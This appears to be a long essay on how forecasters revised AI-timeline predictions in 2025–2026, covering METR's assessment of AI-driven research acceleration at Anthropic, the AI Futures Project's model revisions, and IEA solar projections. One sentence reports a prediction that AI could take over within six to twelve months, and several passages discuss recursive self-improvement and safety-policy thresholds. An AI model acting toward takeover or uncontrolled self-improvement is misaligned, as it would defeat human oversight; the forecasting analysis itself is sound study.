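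The strength of the evidence also mattered in a different kind of experiment. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about a question with even starting odds. People treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were, and they underreacted to strong ones. The estimated switch from overreaction to underreaction comes at a Bayes factor of about 1.8. On the fitted curve, people would treat evidence of 10 to 1 as roughly 5 to 1. They also reacted too little to the number of signals. The same pattern appeared in sports betting and stock options, where prices moved too much long before the outcome and too little just before it.

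For a milestone several years away, an ordinary release is a weak signal, so forecasters will probably overreact to it. They are more likely to underreact to a long run of releases that all point the same way. Both predictions extrapolate from Massey and Wu's experiments with coloured balls, in which subjects were told how often change happened. AI forecasters have to estimate that from one or two examples, which is much harder. They can still write down q and d before the next release, which directs their attention to what the subjects neglected. Experience alone may not be enough, because the subjects improved somewhat in the first few rounds and hardly at all after that.

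### Reactions to GPT-5

Many commentators treated GPT-5 as a disappointment when it came out in August 2025, and some forecasters moved their forecast dates later. METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how much evidence the release provided. The table extends two trends from OpenAI's o3, released 113 days earlier, and compares the results with GPT-5's measured 50% horizon on METR's old and new task suites.

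| | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| Forecast for GPT-5, doubling every seven months | 136 | 175 |
| Forecast for GPT-5, doubling every four months | 179 | 230 |
| GPT-5 as measured | 138 | 214 |

On the old suite, GPT-5's result was almost exactly on the slower trend. But if we assume an error of half a doubling, the Bayes factor in favour of that trend is only about 1.3. On the new suite, which METR introduced five months later, GPT-5's result favours the faster trend by about 1.2 to 1. So the results were weak evidence for either trend, and a forecaster who moved her dates by a year because of them was overreacting. She didn't need hindsight to see this, since she could have calculated the factor of 1.3 in August 2025.

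Some forecasters had expected much faster progress than either trend implied. Anyone who had given a real chance to a horizon of eight hours by that summer was right to lower their forecast a lot when the best model managed about two. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was in roughly that position. He moved his forecast towards later dates after GPT-5 because progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than in earlier years but had included none of the very large jumps he had thought possible.

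### Greenblatt's revision in spring 2026

Greenblatt then reversed direction. Over February and March 2026, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, or more exactly, perhaps 26%.

He gave several reasons in his post for Redwood Research. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above his expectations. He didn't think this alone justified much of an update, since some models are bound to be large jumps, but the next generation beat his expectations again. He had also seen AI systems complete software projects that would take people months or years, some of them using his own setup. He expected a large increase in training compute in 2026 and thought better software around the models would get more out of them than he had previously believed.

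The increase from 15% to 26% seems moderate given his evidence, although two reversals of opinion within a year look like overreaction. In terms of odds, it requires a Bayes factor of only 2 for all of this evidence combined. If his reasons had been four independent pieces of evidence with a factor of 1.5 each, he should have gone to 47%. They weren't independent, because the strong models, the large projects and the gains from better software all partly reflect the same capabilities. He also had evidence on the other side. Models still had poor judgment, which seemed to be improving more slowly than their other abilities, and they did "a lot of stupid stuff" when he tried to automate research projects.

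The movement test counts his revision as excess because he moved towards 50%, but almost any rise from 15% is a move towards 50%. It is more useful to ask how likely the rise should have been beforehand. If his only alternative had been to fall to 10%, the rise to 26% should have had a chance of about 31%. Even if the alternative had been to fall to zero, that chance couldn't have exceeded 58%. A single rise of this size is unremarkable, but similar rises year after year with no falls in between would be a problem.

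Greenblatt raises the best objection himself. He describes his guesses as unstable on reflection, and within a single week he had moved a moderate amount towards later dates just by thinking more. If such changes of mind have a standard deviation of 5 points, they add an average of 0.005 to the movement at each revision, about two fifths of the 0.012 in his spring revision. He replies that he would probably forecast slightly worse if he had to round to the nearest 5% or 10%. He may well be right about accuracy, but readers still can't tell how much of a change in his number comes from new evidence. Averaging estimates from several days before publishing would remove most of this noise with very little extra work.

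### The AI Futures Project's revisions of December 2025 and April 2026

The AI Futures Project also reversed direction in April 2026, four months after its new model had pushed its forecast for the full automation of coding back by three to five years. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything moved about a year and a half earlier, which reversed roughly half of the delay since *AI 2027*.

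The AI Futures Project published its reasons for revising its forecasts. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought Automated Coder would require from three years to one, because he was impressed with Claude Opus 4.6. The group cited the revenue of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, which passed $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. It added that company researchers were standing by their predictions of early automation.

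The faster doubling time mattered most in a simplified calculation that starts from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours. A horizon of three years is 12 doublings away, which takes 66 months at 5.5 months each and 48 months at 4. Lowering the requirement to one year cuts the 48 months to about 42. The faster doubling time therefore accounts for 18 of the 24 months saved. Progress can accelerate in the group's real model, so its dates differ, but the doubling time probably matters most there too.

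The group may seem to have overreacted, because it moved its dates back by years and then undid much of this within four months. The forecasters opened the April post by reminding readers of their promise to update in both directions. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a reversal is embarrassing, since unpredictable revisions should change direction about half the time. But it doesn't show that the revisions were the right size, because the forecaster who went from 50% to 70% to 40% to 80% was also updating in both directions.

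Their stated uncertainty is a better defence. In August 2026, Lifland's 10% and 90% dates for Automated Coder were more than four decades apart. If his distribution had a standard deviation of ten years, its variance would be 100 squared years. A move of three and a half years in one direction and a move of one and a half in the other, each squared and then added, come to only 14.5 squared years. He would need to make many more such swings before anyone could call them excessive. Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates were only about three years apart, so the same swings are harder to defend in his case.

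The evidence for underreaction is at least as good. The group's old estimate of a 5.5-month doubling time was close to METR's trend since 2023. METR had raised the possibility of a four-month doubling time as early as March 2025, so most of the case for the largest change in April existed when the group built its December model. The group's August and November revisions also moved to earlier dates. Three moves in a row in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, so the pattern is only weak evidence of underreaction.

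Some of the April reasons also overlap. The new models' horizons shortened the estimated doubling time, and Opus 4.6 then lowered Kokotajlo's requirement as well. The group also noted that Automated Coder would arrive in 2028 if events moved at about 65% of the pace of *AI 2027*, but the 65% figure rests partly on the same benchmark scores. The researchers' predictions are new evidence only to the extent that the researchers might have changed their minds and didn't. A forecaster who multiplied a separate Bayes factor for each reason would have revised the forecast much too far. The group seems to have treated the softer reasons as support for a change that the horizon data had already justified.

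### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

The median Metaculus forecast for when the first "weakly general AI" will arrive moved later, from April 2027 to August 2028, while benchmark scores kept rising. On its face, this looks like underreaction, or even a reaction in the wrong direction.

The forecasters' reply is that the question isn't about benchmark scores in general. It requires a single system to pass four tests:

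- a Turing test of the kind set for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs that no longer runs
- a score of at least 90% on a difficult set of Winograd problems, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to
- a score at the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college admission exam, working from images of the pages
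- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

Once a system is good enough at mathematics to pass that test, further improvement in mathematics brings it no closer to passing all four. The date depends on whichever of the four tests takes longest to pass, and on someone running all of them on the same system. AI companies have little reason to spend time on an old video game or a defunct contest. If two tests remain and each independently has a 50% chance of being passed by a certain date, the chance that both are passed by then is 25%.

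This explains why better benchmark scores didn't bring the median forward, but not why the median moved back, because the four tests were there all along. Much of the delay may come from waiting. As in the example of the milestone with a constant monthly chance, the median slips by a month for each month without a result, even if nobody changes their view of AI. Sixteen months of waiting would be enough to produce the whole delay.

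Tracking the time remaining until the median date is a simple way to tell waiting from a change of opinion. If that time stays the same, forecasters have only been waiting. If it grows, they have become more pessimistic that anyone will run the tests. If it shrinks, they expect a shorter wait than before, even though the date has moved back. In the summer of 2026, about two years remained.

The crowd may still have made an avoidable mistake. Anyone who read the criteria carefully in 2025 could have guessed that no company would hurry to demonstrate all four tests, and forecasters who learned this only as the months went by revised too slowly. But that would be underreaction to the wording of the question, and very weak evidence of how they respond to a new model.

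## How much of a forecast to change

A forecaster who has decided to revise can adjust a single probability, discard the whole forecasting model, or do something in between. The table lists six responses, ordered by how much of the old forecast they replace.

| Response | What changes | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the forecast | Nothing | The result was well within the stated range |
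| Reweight the scenarios | The probability of each scenario | Some scenarios predicted the result clearly better than others |
| Refit the parameters | Numbers such as the growth rate | Several recent results missed on the same side, and the curve still has the right shape |
| Widen the uncertainty | The range around the central estimate | Misses in both directions were larger than the stated error |
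| Replace the indicator | The measure that the forecast extrapolates | The measure has reached its ceiling, or nobody knows which value corresponds to the milestone |
| Rebuild the model | Which causes the model includes and how they interact | No plausible parameter values reproduce what happened |

How much of a forecast changes has little to do with how far its dates move. Reweighting can shift the median by years, and a completely new model can reproduce the old median. It usually seems best to choose the mildest revision that accounts for the evidence, because heavier revisions involve more choices, which make it easier for a forecaster to end up with the dates she already had in mind.

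### Reweighting four scenarios

Suppose a forecaster describes the next few years with four scenarios that differ in how fast the record ECI score rises. A year later the record has gone up by 22 points, with a standard error of 4. She applies Bayes' rule and leaves the content of each scenario alone. (The probabilities are invented.)

| Scenario | ECI points a year | Probability before | Probability after | Chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 |
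|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 8 | 20% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Steady | 15 | 50% | 36% | 10% |
| Faster | 20 | 20% | 59% | 30% |
| AI-driven | 30 | 10% | 5% | 80% |

Her overall chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 rises from 19% to 25%. Progress was faster than she expected on average, but the AI-driven scenario loses half its probability because 22 points is much closer to 20 than to 30.

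Suppose the record had gone up by 45 points instead. By Bayes' rule, the AI-driven scenario would have a probability of more than 99.99%, and her estimate of the chance of automated research would jump to 80%. But a rise of 45 points or more had only about a 1 in 11,000 chance under that scenario, which would be favored only because such a rise was even less likely under the other three.

She can catch this by calculating the tail probability under all four scenarios together before she reweights. It is 18% for a rise of 22 points and about 1 in 110,000 for a rise of 45. She can also start with a fifth scenario called "something else". Suppose she gives it 5%, scales the others down, and treats every rise from 0 to 100 points as equally likely under it. A rise of 22 points then lowers its probability to under 2%, but a rise of 45 raises it to 98%. "Something else" implies no date for automated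 research, so after a rise of 45 points she has to write new scenarios.

### Refitting the rate and widening the range

Refitting changes a forecast's numbers but keeps its shape. How far to move a growth rate depends on three variances: V for the old estimate of the rate, s² for the new measurement, and D for how much the true rate may have drifted between the two.

$$\text{new rate} = \text{old rate} + \frac{V+D}{V+D+s^2}\,(\text{measured rate} - \text{old rate})$$

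Suppose the old estimate was 15 points a year with a standard error of 3, and last year's measurement was 22 with a standard error of 4. A forecaster who rules out drift in the underlying rate moves her estimate 36% of the way to the new measurement, to 17.5. If she thinks the rate could easily have drifted by 5 points, she moves 68% of the way, to 19.8. Two forecasters can therefore agree on all the data and still revise their forecasts by very different amounts, because they disagree about how far the rate could have drifted.

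One wrong number can throw a forecast off by decades. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report estimated how much computing power it would take to train AGI and how fast the industry's effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms, was growing. Dividing the remaining gap by the growth rate gave a date in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, most of the report's premises held up well, but that date now looks about twenty years too late.

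In a calculation like this, a wrong growth rate is enough to cause such a miss. Effective computing power takes 20 years to grow a trillionfold if it quadruples every year, and 12 years if it grows tenfold every year. In 2023 Tom Davidson added recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, to the model, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. But as Astral Codex Ten points out, self-improvement has barely begun to have effects, so leaving it out can't be why AI progressed faster than the original forecast. It would probably have been better to refit the inputs first.

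A forecaster should widen her stated error when her misses are too large but don't lean to one side. Suppose her last five misses, in standard errors, were +2.1, −1.6, +0.4, −2.3 and +1.8. They average almost zero, but their typical size is about 1.8, so she should make her stated error 1.8 times as large.

Widening a forecast to reflect more uncertainty also raises the probability of early dates. If a forecaster's median for a milestone is the start of 2031 and her standard deviation grows from 2 years to 3.5, the chance that the milestone arrives before 2028 rises from 7% to 20%. Someone who plans around early dates should treat this as a substantial revision, even though the median hasn't moved.

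### August 2026: a new indicator and similar dates

In August the AI Futures Project replaced the time horizon as its main indicator with coding uplift u, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version that Lifland and colleagues used, u − 1 doubles at a constant interval d, so the time left until uplift reaches the level u* that corresponds to Automated Coder is

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u_{\text{now}}-1}$$

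Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the required uplift at 20. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The group's full model, in which the doubling time shortens as automation increases, gave him an earlier date.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians each moved only about half a year earlier despite the new indicator. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizon gave him basically the same answer, and he became somewhat more confident in it.

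That agreement is weaker evidence because the forecasters chose the inputs themselves. The same formula gives May 2027 with an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, both of which the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys. It gives May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in METR's study of programmers, and Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results first, although Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his parameters.

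The switch was still justified because the old indicator was no longer clearly connected to the milestone. The group also kept the revenue and time-horizon versions on its website, so readers could see how changing the indicator affected the dates.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Coding uplift concerns individual engineers. Whether a whole company makes faster progress is a separate question, which METR studied at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its small team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

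METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, contains two estimates that are easy to confuse. The first, a measurement, is that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The second, METR's judgment based on all the evidence, is that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The comparison period begins almost exactly where Epoch AI dates the break in the ECI trend, so this would be double a rate that was already fast.

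METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely contributes on its own. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

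The estimate depends on the method and the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods and falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. METR adds that it may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may also have underestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

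Most of the evidence METR found most informative isn't public. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it used that right extensively in a report that was originally about 100 pages long. METR accepts that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment more than they should. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

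METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely. Research usually has diminishing returns, and AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, so a company would need a remarkable increase in some other input to double its pace. METR's earlier doubt counts in the assessment's favour, because an assessor that changes its mind gives better evidence than one that finds what it expected. However, the estimate is the view of most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the project.

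### One step at Mythos or a steeper slope

Public models alone are consistent with a different account, in which Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos in spring 2026, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Zvi was always sceptical of this account, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he calls it a valid claim based on the public data.

A single step can explain a surprising amount. On an early reading of Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in little more than two, a step of roughly four months. If a company releases models at an even pace for a year and a step of size s comes a fraction τ of the way through, a straight line fitted to that year is steeper by

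$$6s\,\tau(1-\tau)$$

A one-time jump worth four months of progress, in the middle of the year, would add six months of progress to a line fitted to that year's data. The line would rise 1.5 times as fast as the old trend, even though the underlying rate never changed. That factor of 1.5 is the lower end of METR's interval for the benchmark scores.

Progress after Mythos should show which of the two accounts is right. Over the following six months, a step implies six months of progress at the old rate, while a slope of 1.9 times the old rate implies more than eleven. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in that period, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists under the codenames Model 2 (July), Model 3 (August–September) and Model 4 (September–October). Adding newer unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7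 to 1.9. A step in the spring followed by a return to the old rate should have lowered the estimate, so Zvi is probably right that the internal data rule out the simplest version of the step account.

The three models don't rule out a second step, because they came from one company within about three months and presumably share many of the same improvements, which makes them closer to one observation than to three. A chart can also mislead if it dates released models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of training, because the unreleased models then appear ahead of the trend by the usual wait before release.

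Another objection is that Anthropic was catching up. A company that adopts methods its competitors already use can double its own pace for a year without speeding up the frontier, and would slow down once it caught up. The lower figure of 1.4 fits this explanation. If it is below 1.9 only because the earlier rate for all developers was higher, then the others had been progressing about 36% faster than Anthropic before October 2025. Epoch AI's series for public models also shows no further acceleration across the industry up to GPT-6 Astra in September.

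The AI Futures Project's milestones depend on the AI that a company uses internally, so unreleased models are the right evidence for them. Public data only show those models' capabilities after a delay. A forecast of what customers will be able to buy needs less revision in response to this evidence than a forecast of automated research, at least until the models are released.

### The revision of 10 November

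The AI Futures Project published its response five days after METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's findings that AI alone produced a speed-up of 1.7 times. Multiplying the measured excess of 0.9 by METR's 80% and adding the baseline of 1 gives about the same figure.

Speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on things that faster staff don't supply, such as computing power for experiments. If employees had become 12 times as productive, the average answer in the Slack polls, overall progress would have sped up only by roughly the fifth root of that number.

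In even the most aggressive August model, a speed-up of 1.7 times or more had a chance below 4%. The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures, with parameters drawn from each forecaster's distributions. The group didn't have time to find out why the chance was so low, so it filtered the simulations instead, keeping only those in which AI speeds up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo's 50% date had been the end of 2028, and he was the most bullish of the group.

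Filtering is a form of reweighting that gives each simulation a weight of one or zero, which would be appropriate if METR's figure were exact. When a measurement is uncertain, each simulation's weight should instead be the probability of getting that measurement if the simulation were true. The table compares the two methods, assuming measurement error gives METR's figure a 90% range of 1.1 to 2.6. The starting figures are invented, except for the 4%, which comes from the group's forecast.

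| AI-driven speed-up in the simulation | Share before | Share after filtering | Share after weighting | Chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1.1 | 60% | 0% | 32% | 5% |
| about 1.3 | 25% | 0% | 34% | 15% |
| about 1.5 | 11% | 0% | 24% | 35% |
| about 1.8 | 4% | 100% | 10% | 85% |
| Overall chance | 14% | 85% | 23% | |

With these figures, filtering raises the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 from 14% to 85%, while weighting raises it only to 23%. The difference comes from the model's low starting probability for such a large speed-up, not from unusual scepticism about METR, since the assumed error roughly matches METR's own range.

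The forecasters could reply that this starting probability was the mistake. If the model underestimated the speed-up because of a flaw, there is little reason to trust its 4%, and weighting by it preserves the error. This is a good argument against relying on the weighted result, but it also counts against the filtered one, because the surviving simulations come from the same model.

Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, and the predicted dates moved later. Few simulations reached 1.7 by November, and most of those that did were accelerating very sharply, so the first condition alone had selected for extreme growth. A rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is slower than was typical among those simulations. More generally, when simulations are filtered on a single recent data point, that point fixes the level of the trajectory, but the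 model still determines its slope.

### Six ways to extrapolate

The forecasters also made several simpler extrapolations, including one about research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. They treat research taste as a main limit on automated research.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher | Main source of the recent data |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model, November condition only | February 2027 | METR's assessment |
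| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Staff reports, or METR's assessment |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own figures |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes AI software research can feed on itself |
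| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff reports |

The research-taste extrapolation is the group's best answer to anyone who distrusts its feedback loops, because it assumes the recent pace continues without any further speed-up from automation and still gives a date in 2027. The latest date in the table comes from staff reports, the kind of evidence METR trusted least. Lifland and colleagues recognise that self-reports may be too optimistic, but think an exponential curve may be too conservative.

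Six methods look like strong support, but the effective number of independent methods is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.7, six methods are worth about 1.3. The correlation here must be high because most of the methods use Anthropic's data, and several depend on the same acceleration since late 2025. If that acceleration turns out to be a temporary catch-up, most of these dates move later together.

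In their final forecasts, all the forecasters considered a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from around 2030 to 2027. These forecasts are more cautious than the filtered median of February 2027, so the forecasters didn't simply adopt the filter's result.

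### Why the model was wrong

Lifland and colleagues considered whether some of the forecasting model's parameters were wrong or its structure needed to change. They called their analysis highly preliminary and couldn't reach strong conclusions.

If AI's research skills have improved faster than the group's central parameters allowed, filtering picks out the simulations with better parameters, and the dates they give for later events are reasonable. If the model leaves out some way in which AI speeds up research, the surviving simulations reach 1.7 for the wrong reason, and their dates deserve less trust. For example, an improvement that helps mainly with easily checked engineering might raise benchmark scores quickly and then stop producing gains.

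The filtered simulations can be tested because they make predictions about things METR's report didn't measure. Their median date for AI matching a median human researcher's taste is September 2026. When Halstead set his August forecast, he had preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks that a computer can check. METR later found that models couldn't design a useful AI evaluation, which suggests their taste is weaker than those results imply. If AI's research taste on open-ended problems is much weaker than the filtered simulations imply, those simulations attribute the speed-up to the wrong cause.

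One obvious possible cause is the low early speed-up that the group had assumed since *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Restoring a larger early speed-up would be a refit. A rebuild would be needed only if no plausible value for the early speed-up could produce both 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November without contradicting other data, such as the public ECI trend.

### How much one report can support

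Five days gave the forecasters time to apply a filter, but not to work out why their model had been wrong. The filter seems a reasonable stopgap, since waiting for a proper rebuild would have left a forecast on the website that they no longer believed. They also said they thought modelling errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions, and asked readers to correct any mistakes. But a forecaster who has just been badly surprised by her model, and doesn't know why, should widen her range as well as move her central estimate. The listed methods support the new central estimate much better than they support confidence in a single year.

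The reliance on redacted evidence is harder to fix. Zvi takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR had seen the redacted evidence when it said that 1.3 wouldn't surprise it. Readers who assume that this evidence is more decisive than METR's range suggests are counting it twice, because the range already reflects it.

Using one company's data is less of a problem for this forecast than for most, because a Superhuman AI Researcher has to appear at only one company. Rapid progress at Anthropic could bring the milestone closer even if other companies continued at their old pace. The data would be misleading if Anthropic's speed-up were mostly catching up with its competitors, or if AI helped more with the tasks on Anthropic's index than with research in general.

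Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* provides only a partial check on this. Its evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, and Naam says he used little if any Anthropic data because the company hasn't released data of similar detail and quality.

### Reactions and later evidence

How surprising the news was depended on what a forecaster had already taken into account. Zvi was surprised that so many people were surprised. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's assessment, had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The AI Futures Project made its August forecast before that card came out, so it had reason to revise in September. For someone who had updated then, the news in November was that the estimate had moved from at least 1.5 to 1.9 and that someone outside the company had judged AI to be the main cause.

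According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the report greatly surprised other well-informed forecasters too. In his follow-up post, Zvi thought the changes were in the right direction and often corrected an earlier failure to update, but he worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. The AI researcher Paul Christiano went further than most and predicted that AI could take over within six to twelve months.

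Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, thought Anthropic had already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

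Cotra also warned that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A simple series can produce that result. Suppose a year's worth of progress at the old pace now takes six months, and the speed doubles again each time that much progress is made. The next three such steps take six months, three months and six weeks, and the infinite series adds up to one year. If each step multiplies the speed by 1.5 instead, the total is 18 months, and at 1.2 it is three years. METR's data can't yet distinguish between these factors, which is a good reason to forecast a wide range of dates after a report of this kind.

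METR saw no important bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. The compounding argument depends heavily on this conclusion, because a shortage of computing power for experiments would make each new speed-up smaller than the last.

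Other companies' statements point in the same direction as METR's report, but none is a comparable measurement. *2027*, a post by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on 28 October that AI was already improving the company's training and release speed. The post also says that OpenAI's system card of 17 November rated its latest Astra model "High" on AI self-improvement. Companies have commercial reasons to make such claims, and the rating doesn't include a speed-up factor that a forecaster could use.

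Better evidence may come from Anthropic. McCandlish promised a report in which the company analyzes its own speed of progress. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a separate arrangement from October, in which six METR employees work inside the company with access broadly like that of its own risk teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

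Public scores will provide a slower test. If the record ECI score starts rising at 30 points a year, it will take a little over four months to exceed the trend of 15 points a year by two standard errors, or about 5.4 points.

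## Forecast revisions in solar power, gene sequencing and chips

AI forecasters have only one or two changes of trend to learn from, but other technologies have longer records. Four episodes are especially useful: the official projections for solar power, the sharp fall in the cost of reading a genome after 2007, Nvidia's revenue guidance of May 2023, and the drop in Nvidia's share price after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. For each, we can ask what people forecast, when they could have known the forecast was wrong, how far they revised it, and whether that revision was right given the evidence they had.

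### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a World Energy Outlook every autumn. Each edition contains several scenarios, and the central one is based on policies that governments have adopted or announced. The table compares that scenario's solar projections with the actual figures, in gigawatts (GW) of capacity.

| Outlook | Projection | Outcome |
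|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW added in 2015 | About 50 GW |
| 2010 | 180 GW in place by 2024 | Reached by January 2015 |
| 2015 | About 34 GW added a year, on average | 135 GW in 2020 |
| 2018 | Additions fall to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 135 GW in 2020, 593 GW in 2024 |

Most of these comparisons come from critics. The first is from *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) in Unearthed, which the campaign group Greenpeace publishes. The second is from a study described in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics to again highlight IEA’s unrealistic renewable scenarios* (2015). The 34 GW figure is from Breyer's *Why does the IEA keep underestimating solar and wind?* (2015), and the projected decline is from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). But the IEA also accepts, in the questions and answers for its *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020),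 that solar growth far outstripped many projections, including its own.

The figure for 2024 is from a pv magazine column by Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, and it implies growth of about 32% a year since 2015. A 2015 forecast that annual additions would stay at 50 GW would have been too low for 2024 by a factor of 12. Even a forecast of 20% growth a year would have given only 258 GW.

The IEA revised its solar forecasts every year. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook*, by the energy researcher Koomey, describes how each edition raised the starting point to match the latest installations, then projected roughly constant annual additions. Ramez Naam made much the same complaint to pv magazine in 2015. The IEA was treating each year's excess as a one-time rise in annual installations, when a steeper growth trend explained the repeated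 misses far better. Anyone who had read a few past editions could have predicted that the next revision would be upwards, which is a sign that the IEA was revising too little.

The IEA replies that none of its scenarios is a forecast. Its director, Fatih Birol, explained in 2015 that the agency bases its projections on government support at the time and raises them if that support increases. The answers published in 2020 give the example of China, which greatly strengthened its solar policies after 2007. On this view, the projections remain untested because they assumed that government support wouldn't change, and it did.

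This is a reasonable defence of the early outlooks, but it doesn't explain all the misses. Koomey points out that the cost of a solar panel falls by 20–25% each time cumulative production doubles. Suppose the world has 500 GW of solar power and adds 100 GW a year for twenty years. The total grows fivefold, which is 2.3 doublings, so panels become 40–49% cheaper. At that price, buyers would probably install more of them each year, even if no government changed its policies.

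The IEA also publishes five-year market outlooks, which it does call forecasts. Its *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* (2025) describes the latest one as a medium-term forecast. According to PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019), these forecasts had also seriously understated installations. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021) reports that in May 2021 the IEA raised its renewables forecast by about 25%, six months after the previous one. The raised forecast of 145 GW of solar for 2021 was still well below other estimates.

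Birol also argued that the IEA's climate scenario, which assumes strong support for solar, was "on the dot". Energi og Klima, a Norwegian publication, found that this scenario fitted past additions best. But Pielke (2025), in *Hits and Misses*, looked at outlooks up to 2022 and found that actual additions had far exceeded even the scenarios designed to meet climate goals. In the 2022 net-zero scenario, additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040, but actual additions were within about 10% of that in 2024. By then the IEA had underestimated solar power itself as well as the policies supporting it.

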